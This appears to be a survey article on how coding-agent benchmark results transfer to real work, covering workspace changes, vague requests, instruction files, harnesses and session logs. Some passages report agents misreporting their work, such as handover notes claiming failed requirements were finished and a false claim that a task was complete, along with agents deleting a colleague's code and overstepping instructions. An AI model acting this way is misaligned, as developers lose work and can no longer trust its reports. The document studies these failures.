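Both continuations share everything up to the change, so an earlier mistake can't explain a difference between them. It could if they were two separate runs, because even runs with identical setups tend to diverge early.

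The benchmark has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 kinds of change, including edits by users and colleagues, replaced processes, expired sessions, revised goals and outdated test results. The software introduces each change at nine points, which gives 1,080 pairs of continuations per agent. Huang and colleagues included a change only if ignoring it could turn a success into a failure and the agent could still succeed with the tools it had.

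All 17 agents did worse after a change. The table shows the six with the highest success rates in unchanged runs.

| Agent | Success, unchanged | Success, changed | Share of unchanged successes that also succeeded after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35% | 24.79% | 30.20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01% | 18.33% | 26.02% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.76% | 16.09% | 26.54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22% | 12.56% | 23.94% |
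| Kimi-K3 | 31.41% | 12.09% | 25.12% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 29.37% | 10.29% | 29.15% |

Success rates do not carry over to the altered workspaces, but the ranking of the agents stays almost the same. The top eight agents keep their exact order, and the rank correlation across all 17 is 0.98. However, these agents are easy to rank because their success rates in the unchanged workspaces range from 10.71% to 67.35%.

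Part of the drop comes from a stricter standard. After the workspace changes, the agent also has to check its current state before making the first edit and carry out any recovery steps in the right order, so an agent that writes correct code without checking still fails. In some scenarios the agent also has no command for running tests, which is unusual on a developer's machine.

A different caution applies to the last column of the table, because two continuations from the same state can end differently by luck. If Astra had a 67.35% chance of success in every case, a second unchanged continuation would succeed in only 67% of the cases where the first did. The right comparison for Astra's 30.20% is therefore somewhere between 67% and 100%. This luck doesn't bias the fall from 67.35% to 24.79%.

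For two kinds of change, no agent ever succeeded in both the changed and unchanged continuations. In one kind, a tool, permission or session changes so that earlier calls stop working. In the other, the agent's evidence, such as a test result, describes an earlier state, and the agent has to fetch current evidence. These zeros may not mean that agents are completely unable to adapt, because in Huang and colleagues' case studies, GPT-5.6 Sol failed all four of the scenarios they examined from these two kinds even without the change. A pair can't count as a success if the unchanged half fails, so those four results don't show whether the agent could handle the change.

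Old context seems to be part of the difficulty. For five of the agents, Huang and colleagues first added a notice of the change, then added a refreshed view of the current state, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised the rate of success in both continuations by 6 to 9 points, and the last step helped most in four of the five agents. A harness could take all three steps without a better model. More tokens helped much less once an agent had four million to use after the change.

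### A colleague's work lost while every test passes

One case study concerns Django, a web framework that records each change to a database's structure as a migration and tries to drop steps that cancel each other out. The task was to make Django drop a step that adds an index (a structure that speeds up searches) when a later step removes the same index.

While GPT-5.6 Sol was working, a simulated colleague added the method `can_reduce_index_with`, which let other code decide whether two index operations may cancel out. The agent noticed the method and at first called it from its own fix. Later it deleted the method and compared the model and index names directly instead.

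All 39 of the task's original tests passed, so SWE-bench would have counted the task as solved. Those tests predate the colleague's edit and can't detect that the method is missing, but Huang and colleagues' additional check did. In a real project, any code the colleague had written to use the method would crash. The same agent succeeded in the unchanged continuation, where there was no colleague's work to lose.

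Ordinary grading would miss other losses too. In the 24 case studies, Sol succeeded in 11 unchanged continuations and kept four of those successes after the change. In five of the seven it lost, the code still passed the check for the task itself. Some of these failures would cause real trouble. In Fluentd, a log collector, the agent's fix accepted a confirmation from a worker process that had already been replaced. Others are more debatable. In scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the agent failed because it had edited a test file outside the permitted scope, though many teams would welcome an extra test.

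### Edits that conflict with the task

In the Django case, the agent should have kept the other person's edit. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite situation, in which a user's edit is wrong. For each of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a separate agent wrote a faulty edit, averaging seven lines, to code that the task depends on. With this edit in place, even the official fix failed the tests. When the tested agent opened that code, the test software inserted the edit, up to three times, along with a message from a simulated user.

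The faulty edits lowered the resolve rate of nine models by an average of 7.7 points, with drops ranging from 1.3 to 16.5. Tan and colleagues also gave seven of the models a small edit that fitted the task but didn't solve it. The resolve rate of those seven fell by an average of 0.1 points, compared with 7.2 points with the faulty edits. Agents can therefore cope with another person changing the code, but they struggle when the changes conflict with the task.

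The ranking changed more than in SWE-Shift. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed first and second, but MiniMax M2.7 fell from third to eighth. Only about 6 points separated third from eighth before the edits.

In 63% of the failures that Tan and colleagues audited, the agent left the faulty code in place. This may not always be the agent's mistake, since a developer who announces an edit usually wants to keep it. An agent that always restored its own version would do well on SWE-Touch but badly on the SWE-Shift scenarios in which a colleague's work has to survive, and an agent that always deferred to people would do the reverse. A good agent has to work out which edits are compatible with the task, and neither benchmark alone tests that. The three models that appear in both studies rank in the same order by how well they retain their successes (Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiniMax M2.7), but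 three are too few to show that one skill underlies both results.

### Missing tools, failing networks and stray files

Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DuMateBench*, disturbed the workspace in several ways at once. They rebuilt 200 tasks from anonymised user sessions on DuMate, a commercial agent platform, and ran them in containers with three kinds of trouble:

- Missing tools. The container holds Python and general utilities, but not necessarily the packages that the task needs. The agent gets two processors, 8 GB of memory and 30 minutes.
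- Unstable services. Every 45 seconds, the software may break the lookup of internet addresses (35% chance), slow the connection and drop data (45%) or block a destination (25%). Each fault lasts 6 to 10 seconds. The first attempt to read text from an image also fails. The connection to the model itself is unaffected.
- Distracting files. The workspace keeps old files and notes from the user's session. In a separate experiment, the researchers added more, such as outdated copies with similar names and files with conflicting values.

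At those rates, at least one network fault begins at 73% of the 45-second checks, and the network is faulty for up to 19% of the run, which is more than most offices would tolerate for long.

Missing tools and network faults were present in every run, so their effect on scores can't be calculated the way the effect of the distracting files can. Niu and colleagues classified 50 incomplete runs from each of two harnesses and attributed 24% of DuMate's and 6% of Claude Code's mainly to the environment or dependencies. Without runs in an undisturbed container, it is unclear how many of those would have succeeded in one.

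In the clutter experiment, the researchers ran five harnesses with Claude Opus 4.8, first with only the natural clutter and then with added distractors affecting up to ten of each task's files. The high-clutter scores below are calculated from the losses they report.

| Harness | Score, natural clutter | Loss in points | Score, high clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuMate | 85.5 | 1.7 | 83.8 |
| Hermes | 81.8 | 20.1 | 61.7 |
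| Claude Code | 81.4 | 18.5 | 62.9 |
| OpenCode | 79.8 | 10.5 | 69.4 |
| OpenClaw | 58.2 | 9.5 | 48.7 |

The gap between harnesses depended on how cluttered the workspace was. Hermes led OpenCode by 2 points with natural clutter but trailed it by nearly 8 with high clutter. All runs used the same model, so the difference comes from the harnesses. DuMate's loss was small, perhaps partly because its own users supplied the tasks.

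These scores combine fixed checks, such as whether a file exists and opens (30%), with a language model's grades for quality (70%), so they are not success rates. They also cover both programming and office work. Of the 200 tasks, 89 involve writing code, and many of those also require a report, a presentation or an image. The other 111 involve no coding. Niu and colleagues don't report the effect of clutter on the two groups separately. Hermes lost 20 points on average, so if clutter helped neither group, its loss on coding tasks could be anywhere from 0 to 45 points. The experiment is good evidence that stray files can hurt an agent's performance, but it can't be used to estimate how much they would hurt an agent repairing a repository.

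### Failed calls and changed formats

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested milder disturbances one at a time. They scored an agent's robustness to each as its accuracy with the disturbance divided by its accuracy without it, capped at 1. With a score of 0.90, an agent that normally solves 80% of tasks would solve 72%.

They used this ratio for three measures:

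- Fault robustness covers failed calls to tools and services, such as timeouts, server errors and refusals because of too many requests.
- Environment robustness covers changes of format that leave the meaning intact. A flight database might return "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", or rename `flight_number` to `flightNumber`.
- Prompt robustness covers reworded requests, including ones with typos and abbreviations.

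Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the results for 15 agents, combined over two benchmarks.

| Measure | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault robustness | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Environment robustness | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Rewording the request did more harm than technical faults, which did little. The tests used GAIA, which asks questions that require web browsing and file handling, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. Neither involves repairing a repository. On GAIA, the more open-ended of the two, Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA* reports scores as low as 0.77 for faults, 0.67 for changed formats and 0.60 for rewording. The agents with those scores solved at most 35% of the questions to begin with. The three that solved over 60% kept at least 93% of their successes under both faults and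 changed formats.

Another reason for the high fault scores is that agents rarely saw a fault. The software triggered a fault in 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode, it then retried the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of calls returned an error to the agent. An agent that made 20 calls had about a one in three chance of seeing at least one error.

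The way each experiment disturbed the tools helps explain why these results differ from those of SWE-Shift, where no agent achieved a paired success when a tool or session changed. Rabanser and colleagues' software hid most faults and translated renamed parameters back before running a call. In SWE-Shift, the old call stopped working midway through the task and the agent had to discover the new one. The same agent could therefore be robust to tool problems in one experiment and not in the other. Rabanser and colleagues say that their disturbances cover only some of what agents face in practice.

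### From the effect of a change to the overall loss

All these experiments estimate what a disturbance costs when it occurs. A developer's overall loss also depends on how often it occurs, which none of them measures. If a share f of tasks has a disturbance, and the disturbed tasks are otherwise like the rest, the transport formula becomes:

```
overall success = success without − f × (success without − success with)
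```

For GPT-6 Astra in SWE-Shift, the difference in brackets is 67.35 − 24.79 = 42.56 points. The frequencies in this table are invented.

| Share of tasks with a change of this kind | Overall loss | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 points | 66.9% |
| 10% | 4.3 points | 63.1% |
| 50% | 21.3 points | 46.1% |

The same experimental result is therefore compatible with either a loss too small to notice or one that removes nearly a third of the agent's successes. The loss may be near the first row for a freelancer who leaves the project alone while the agent works, but it could be much closer to the last row for a team of 20 working on the same few files.

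The frequency in the formula covers only changes like those in the experiment. Huang and colleagues excluded changes that an agent could safely ignore, which probably make up most changes in a busy repository. They also weighted the 12 kinds of change equally, and no real team has that mix. Astra achieved a paired success (success in both continuations, or a verified finish before the change) in 57.3% of cases when a colleague changed code that the task depended on indirectly, but in none when tools or sessions changed. Its paired success rate would be about 52% on a team where 90% of changes were of the first kind and 10% of the second, and about 6% if those proportions were reversed.

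Tan and colleagues also analysed SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions, and found that users had changed the code in 59.0% of them. This figure includes harmless edits that have almost no effect. Whether it matters for choosing an agent depends on how many of the changes conflict with the task. MiniMax M2.7 led Qwen 3.7 Max by 1.3 points without faulty edits and trailed by 7.6 with them, so the two would be level if about 15% of tasks contained such an edit. If each session is treated as one task and a tenth of the users' changes conflicted, about 6% of tasks would be affected and M2.7 would keep a small lead. If half conflicted, about 30% would be affected and Qwen would lead by about 1.3 points. Both leads are small enough to be due to chance, but the calculation shows that ranking the agents requires knowing what users' edits did as well as how common they were.

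The share of tasks affected also depends on how long the agent works. If a relevant change had a 2% chance of arriving in any ten minutes (another invented figure), it would affect 2% of ten-minute tasks but 62% of eight-hour tasks. With Astra's drop, the loss would be under 1 point for short tasks and about 26 points for long ones. A slower agent would encounter more changes than a faster one on the same work, so two agents that handle changes equally well could still lose different amounts.

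## Experiments on requests, project context and harnesses

Developers' requests usually contain less information than benchmark tasks and may arrive over several messages. Their repositories may also contain standing instructions for agents, and they may use a different harness, which gives the model different tools and shows it different parts of the project. Most experiments on these differences keep the tasks and tests the same, so they isolate causes better than the comparisons of Linux with Windows did.

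### What developers leave out of a request

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared developers' requests with benchmark task descriptions. They took the first request from each session in SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions, and kept the 718 that asked for software work. They used a language model to sort the content of these requests and of 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro into types of information. A bug report can contain the observed problem, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the bug, details of the environment and other remarks. A feature request can contain the feature, the motivation for it and other remarks.

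In 88% of the real requests, developers gave only the problem or feature, sometimes with a remark such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were this sparse. The real requests mostly lacked particular kinds of information, but they weren't always short. They averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 in four benchmarks.

To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues created several versions of each of 381 benchmark tasks, changing only the information and wording of the request and keeping the same repository, official fix and tests. Seven models attempted the original and realistic versions three times each in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that gives the model only a command line.

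| Model | Original request | Realistic request | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 |

The average drop is 6.4 points. Every model lost between 10% and 16% of its original score, so the ratios between models' scores stay nearly the same even though the scores themselves don't transfer.

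Of the 21 pairs of models, 19 kept their order. The other two changed because MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second. Kim and colleagues report that the gap between its score and Qwen3.7 Plus's shifted by a statistically significant 3.7 points, but the average scores in the table give a shift of only 1.5. The models in second to fifth place started within 2 points of one another, too close for the original order to mean much. A buyer who relied on that order to choose Qwen3.7 Plus over MiMo V2.5 Pro would still have paid more, about 16 cents per realistic task instead of 6.5.

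The researchers also removed one type of information at a time, using four of the models.

| Change to the request | Tasks | Average effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Casual wording, all information kept | Bug fixes | 0.0 |
| Casual wording, all information kept | Features | −1.8 |
| Other remarks, environment details and reproduction steps removed | Bug fixes | −1.8 in total |
| Desired behaviour removed | Bug fixes | −8.0 |
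| Motivation removed | Features | −3.4 |

Removing the desired behaviour from the request caused a significant loss for all four models. When the motivation was removed, only DeepSeek V4 Flash's loss of 7.1 points was significant by itself. None of the effects of wording was significant. Developers could therefore get better results by adding a sentence that says what the program ought to do. Only about 5% of the real requests included the desired behaviour or the motivation.

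Environment details had no measurable benefit, but the benchmark may have made them unnecessary. The fail-to-pass tests fail inside the container, so the agent can usually reproduce the problem and find the relevant versions there. A developer who reports a bug from a Windows laptop to an agent in a Linux container has information that the agent can't look up. Kim and colleagues accept that such details may be essential for particular bugs.

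The 6.4-point drop may overstate the loss over a whole session. Each agent got only one message, whereas a developer who sees a wrong guess can correct it in the next one. Some agents may also have made sensible guesses that the tests rejected, since OpenAI's audits found many tests that require unstated details. The realistic set contains only sparse requests, while 12% of real requests contain more detail. If agents lost nothing on those, the average drop would be about 5.6 points. All seven models were much weaker than the strongest available, which may be better at inferring what a developer wants.

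Garg, Steenhoek and Huang at Microsoft ran a similar experiment earlier, in *Saving SWE-Bench*. They used patterns from real developer interactions to rewrite, or "mutate", benchmark issues into messages like those people send to agents. They also kept the repository task the same and put the request in a single message, but as Kim and colleagues point out, each mutation changed several properties of the request at once. A lower score could therefore come from missing facts, the wording or both. The RealSWE results suggest that missing facts matter much more than wording. Benchmarks built from real sessions, including one from Meta, use authentic prompts, but their tasks change along with the prompts.

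### The same requirements over several messages

Developers often ask agents for things other than bug fixes and new features. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) studied 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used an agent inside JetBrains' programming tools in their everyday work. A language model sorted about 14,000 user messages into 16 kinds of request. Bug fixes made up 25.9% of the messages and new features 18.9%, whereas these two kinds account for 93.8% of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Engineers also asked questions about the code, requested plans and reviews, and told the agent to run commands. The percentages are approximate, since three classifier models agreed on only 76% of labels on average.

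About half the sessions (50.9%) had a single message, and 33% had at least three. First messages averaged 31 words, while the SWE-chat requests in RealSWE averaged the equivalent of well over 200 words of ordinary English. The two teams selected messages differently, which may explain part of this gap. However, when Slinko and colleagues applied one method to long sessions from three public collections, the mix of requests still differed from one collection to the next. For example, execution and planning dominate SWE-chat. Slinko and colleagues conclude that no single pattern of use is realistic for everyone, so benchmark designers should state which users their benchmark represents.

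Their pilot experiment tested whether results change when a request arrives in stages. A language model split the descriptions of SWE-Bench Pro tasks into three messages without adding or dropping requirements. The agent had to be able to act on each message immediately. The researchers kept 700 of the 731 public tasks. The agent received the messages in sequence in the same conversation, and the original tests graded the final code. Four models attempted both the original and split versions three times.

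Splitting the request roughly doubled the cost but didn't consistently change the resolve rate. The effects were mixed across models and mostly no larger than the variation between runs. To check whether the rewriting itself had an effect, the researchers also combined the three new messages into one and ran this version once for each of three models. Any difference from the original would come from the rewriting, and any difference from the split version would come from sending the request in stages.

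Slinko and colleagues then added questions about the repository to 255 of the tasks, to make the sessions look more like real ones. They measured the resemblance with a score:

```
alignment = 100 × (S_length × S_type × S_order)^(1/3)
```

Each S runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the benchmark matches real sessions in the number of messages, the kinds of request, or the order in which those kinds follow one another. Splitting alone scored 59.6, and the best arrangement of questions raised this to 77.8. Again, resolve rates did not change consistently across models. The original one-message tasks scored zero only because the target excluded sessions with fewer than three messages, but half of sessions contain one message, and the original tasks match those in length.

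The JetBrains pilot is evidence that not every realistic feature lowers scores. Both the pilot and RealSWE made requests more realistic, but only RealSWE removed information and found a consistent drop. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that users' edits hurt agents' performance when the edits conflicted with the task, but made almost no difference when they fitted it. Evaluators therefore can't estimate performance in real use by subtracting a few points for each way in which a benchmark is artificial.

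The pilot found "no stable change", but it could easily have missed a 2-point loss. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which was typical on SWE-bench Verified, the difference between two three-run averages has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. Slinko and colleagues ran no significance tests. The messages were also complete and fixed in advance, whereas real users forget requirements and react to what the agent has done.

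The doubled cost could also reduce success where budgets are tight. Some published SWE-Bench Pro runs stopped at $2 per task. Under such a limit, an agent that needs twice as much money would run out on tasks it could otherwise solve.

### Instruction files in the repository

Many developers try to supply missing context in a file that the agent reads at the start of every task, usually named AGENTS.md or, for Claude Code, CLAUDE.md. The file might describe the repository's layout, give the test command and set out coding conventions. Over 60,000 public repositories have one, and several harnesses can generate one.

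*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. The projects in older benchmarks don't have them, so the researchers built 138 new Python tasks from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written one. They also tested generated files on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. Four agents attempted each task once per condition: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

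| Comparison | Tasks | Average change in success | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated file instead of none | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points | 0.87 |
| Generated file instead of none | New tasks | −2 points | 0.37 |
| Developers' file instead of none | New tasks | +2.4 points | 0.21 |
| Developers' file instead of generated file | New tasks | About +4 points | 0.038 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the files made no difference. Only the last comparison has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and one such result among four comparisons is weak evidence. The gain of 2.4 points in the third row, with a p-value of 0.21, is compatible with anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 6, so it doesn't show that developers' files are useless.

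The effect on cost was clearer. Generated files raised it by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and developers' files raised it by about 19%. Agents followed the instructions, so they ran more tests and read more files. When a file mentioned the package manager uv, for instance, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times otherwise. But descriptions of the repository's layout didn't help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps. GPT-5.1 mini even took extra steps to find and read the instruction file when its text was already in context.

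The files probably had little chance to help in this experiment. Many of the original issues were vague, so a language model rewrote all the new tasks as detailed descriptions, including the expected behaviour that developers usually leave out. The project also already worked in a container, so setup instructions were less useful than they would be on a new laptop. The tests check whether the code works, but many teams write these files to make agents follow their conventions. The files could therefore reduce the time a team spends correcting style without raising the resolve rate.

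### Requirements spread among colleagues

In a company, other people know much of the missing information. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the agent has to collect it from them. It has 101 assignments in 101 real repositories and 11 programming languages, set in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. Each colleague has particular responsibilities and knows only part of what the agent needs.

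*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a typical run. The agent gets a brief of about 200 words, a project board, documents and old chats. The requirements are spread across six colleagues on average. The agent has eight hours to find them, resolve contradictions, write and test the code, and leave a handover note. The average reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines of production code in 60 files.

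| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

The other eight models completed at most one assignment each. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the highest scores in RealSWE, typically sent its colleagues no messages and obtained about 2% of the requirements they held.

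An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass. This rule alone can turn a fairly high test pass rate into a very low completion rate. In a simplified model where an assignment has n requirements and the agent meets each one independently with probability p, the chance of completing the assignment is pⁿ.

| Requirements | p = 63% | p = 79% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 79% |
| 5 | 10% | 31% |
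| 10 | 1% | 9% |

If failures were independent, the completion rate with five or six requirements would be roughly the observed 8%. In the control experiment, GPT-6 Astra received all the requirements at the start, and its share of passed tests rose by about 16 points to almost 79%. Under the same assumption, its completion rate should have risen from 8% to about 28%, but it stayed at 8 of 101.

Failures therefore don't seem to be independent. Most assignments probably contain at least one requirement that the agent can't meet even when told about it. Some tests may also demand unstated details, which is more likely in an assignment that spans 60 files. Scattered requirements explain about 16 points of Astra's test failure rate but none of its incomplete assignments, since it completed no more assignments when the requirements weren't scattered. The completion rate of under 8% is therefore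 poor evidence that working with colleagues makes agents fail.

The detailed analysis of Claude Opus 5.5 shows that it failed to collect some requirements and didn't implement others correctly. On average, it sent 93% of its first questions about project board items to the responsible colleague, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. It never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% concerned one that the agent knew about but didn't implement correctly. Its handover notes listed 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of those (31%) failed their tests, so a developer would have to check all of them again.

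Other benchmarks have a similar gap between partial and complete success. *RealCLI* (2026) tests agents that work through a command line. In a subset of its failed runs, 45.7% passed at least 90% of the checks. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that runs on Stripe's benchmark of payment integrations scored 78.1% on average, but only 29.4% passed every required check. A nearly finished change can save time for a developer who reviews and completes it, but is of little use to a company that wants to merge changes without review.

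Strict grading and simulated colleagues don't always produce very low scores. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 workdays with 15 colleagues each and counts a day as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days, although 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. The work is general company business, so these results are weak evidence about writing 3,000 lines of code, but they show that the strongest agents can manage some long assignments that depend on other people.

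SWE-CoWork also uses a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to simulate the colleagues. Real colleagues might answer more slowly or less clearly, but they might also notice a misunderstanding and correct it without being asked.

### The same model in different harnesses

Each of these results comes from a model running in a particular harness. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, argue that reporting scores by model name is a mistake because a benchmark score measures the whole system, including the harness, the environment and the context the agent receives. In companies, the system often also includes software that breaks goals into tasks, assigns them to agents and sends failed work back with feedback from tests or reviewers. They recommend that leaderboards require details of all these parts and at least one run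 in which something other than the model changes.

All six authors work at Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents, so they stand to gain if buyers pay more attention to parts other than the model. But *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, reaches the same basic conclusion, that benchmark scores mix the effect of the harness with those of the model, the prompts and incidental settings.

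The size of the harness's effect is less certain. Gorinova and colleagues' main evidence comes from Terminal-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.6 was run in nine harnesses and scored between 58.0%, in Anthropic's own Claude Code, and 79.8%. The gap is far too large to be luck, but these are leaderboard entries, not a controlled experiment. Teams may have used different settings for how long the model reasons, which Gorinova and colleagues say can change the result. *SWE-rebench* (2025) warns that developers often tune harnesses on parts of SWE-bench and add retries, or generate several solutions and choose the best. A developer who switches from the lowest-scoring harness to the highest would probably gain less than 22 percentage points on ordinary work.

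Three other sources allow comparisons with the same models:

- *SWE-ABS* (2026) lists entries from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, including two models that each appear in two harnesses.
- *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) introduces SWE-RPG, for which the researchers paired several models with each of three harnesses.
- *WideSWE* (2026) tests changes that span several repositories and runs one GPT model in both Codex and Claude Code.

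| Comparison | Lowest harness | Highest harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 79.8% | 21.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.0% | 4.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 |
| SWE-RPG, average over the models | 28.5% | 33.0% | 4.5 |
| WideSWE, GPT model (share of fail-to-pass tests) | 76.38% | 81.74% | 5.4 |

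Outside Terminal-Bench, the gaps between harnesses are 3 to 5.4 points, enough to reorder the top of a leaderboard but much less than the difference between a weak model and a strong one. SWE-RPG gives the best comparison because it varied both models and harnesses. The models' averages ranged from 22.3% to 46.6%, a spread more than five times that of the harnesses, so the choice of model mattered most on that benchmark. Gorinova and colleagues write that the model is a small part of what people use in practice, which may be true of the amount of software involved.

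Grading also affects the measured gap between harnesses. *SWE-ABS* adds stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified. With the stricter tests, the gap between the two harnesses grew from 4.4 to 9.8 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 3.2 to 8.6 points for Gemini 3 Pro. Scores fell more for the simpler harness, mini-SWE-agent, with both models, so more of its incomplete fixes had apparently passed the original tests. Two models are too few to establish a general pattern.

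Some of a harness's advantage may come from spending more. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compares a single agent with a harness that runs several copies of the model in parallel. In one set of comparisons at equal cost, the gaps between them were no larger than the 3 to 8 points that separated two runs of the same setup, except with GPT-5.6 Sol, where the single agent stayed 5.5 to 8.7 points behind on one task. Buyers should therefore compare harnesses at the same cost.

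Some evidence suggests that a harness helps some models more than others, so buyers may not be able to rely on a ranking measured in a different harness from their own. In Jin and colleagues' Linux tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro led Claude Sonnet 5 by 10 points when both used SWE-agent, but trailed it by 2 when each used its best harness. In WideSWE, Gemini running in Claude Code passed only 8.7% of the fail-to-pass tests, but nobody ran it in a harness designed for it, so it is unclear whether the low score was due to the model or to its pairing with Claude Code.

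## What logs of real sessions show

Experiments can measure how much an outdated file or a vague request hurts an agent's performance, but not how often agents encounter either one in real work. Logs of real sessions can help researchers estimate that frequency because they record what the developer asked, which commands the agent ran and what those commands returned. But real sessions have no hidden tests, so researchers have to infer failure from other signs, such as a developer's complaint or code that was never added to the project.

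### Complaints in 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* relies on users' complaints to identify agents' failures. It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public repositories. SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with agents as text files, recorded 14,789 of them. Some developers upload these files to GitHub with their code, and the researchers searched for them there in April 2026. The other 5,785 sessions come from the first release of SWE-chat, the collection that also supplied RealSWE's requests. About 12,200 sessions took place in a code editor such as Cursor and about 8,300 at a command line, mostly in Claude Code.

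A failure counts only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to its work. The researchers found and labelled these episodes in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session as a whole and extracted 29,896 possible episodes, with quotations as evidence.
2. In a second pass, the model rejected every claim that the quotations didn't support. This left 16,118 episodes, or 54%.
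3. The model labelled each episode's symptom, cause, damage and resolution.
4. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. On another 100, they agreed on the correct labels and compared the model's with them. The model was right on 84% of symptoms, 72% of causes and 64% of damage ratings.

An episode can have several symptoms, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

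| Symptom | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
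| Ran a malformed or misdirected command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

| Cause | All episodes |
|---|---|
| Failed to follow a clear instruction | 36.5% |
| Unclear from the log | 26.9% |
| Request left room for interpretation | 15.4% |
| Acted before checking the project | 11.1% |
| Expanded the task | 9.5% |
| Lost earlier context | 4.3% |
| Default habit overrode a stated preference | 2.4% |

Benchmark tests would miss many of these complaints. In one session, an agent reported that all ten parts of a task were in place, and the developer replied that a database column was missing. Tests might catch the missing column, but they would not penalise the agent's false report.

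### Complaints that trace to the environment

The last row of the symptom table, with about 460 episodes, is the category closest to environment problems. It includes operating-system mismatches, wrong file paths, malformed commands and checks run against the wrong target. The study doesn't count these separately, so the share due to operating-system mismatches alone must be below 2.9%.

One of these episodes is the session in which PowerShell rejected an agent's `&&`. The developer had asked the agent to deploy the latest code to the production site, and the agent wrote its first command in Bash, the usual command language on Linux. When the developer replied with the error message, the agent said it would run the two instructions separately. The mistake added one exchange and damaged nothing, but it would never have appeared in a benchmark container that runs Bash.

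The 2.9% also leaves out some environment problems, because the list of causes has no category for them. The researchers attributed the PowerShell error to a default habit. In another session, a build failed on Netlify, a web-hosting service, because a setting on the build machine turned warnings into errors. The agent insisted that the files in the error messages didn't exist and blamed an outdated configuration. This counts as a misdiagnosis with an unclear cause, although the build machine's setting contributed to the failure.

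Agents can also recover from environment errors before the developer objects, in which case the study records no episode. A failed command usually returns an error message, which the agent can act on at once. Among episodes with a visible resolution, agents corrected about 20% of command errors themselves, compared with 3% of all failures.

Command errors also tend to recur. When two consecutive sessions in a repository both contained a failure, the second was about four times as likely as usual to have a command error if the first had one. No other symptom persisted as strongly. The machine or the project's setup could explain this, since both stay the same between sessions, but the developer and the agent often stay the same too.

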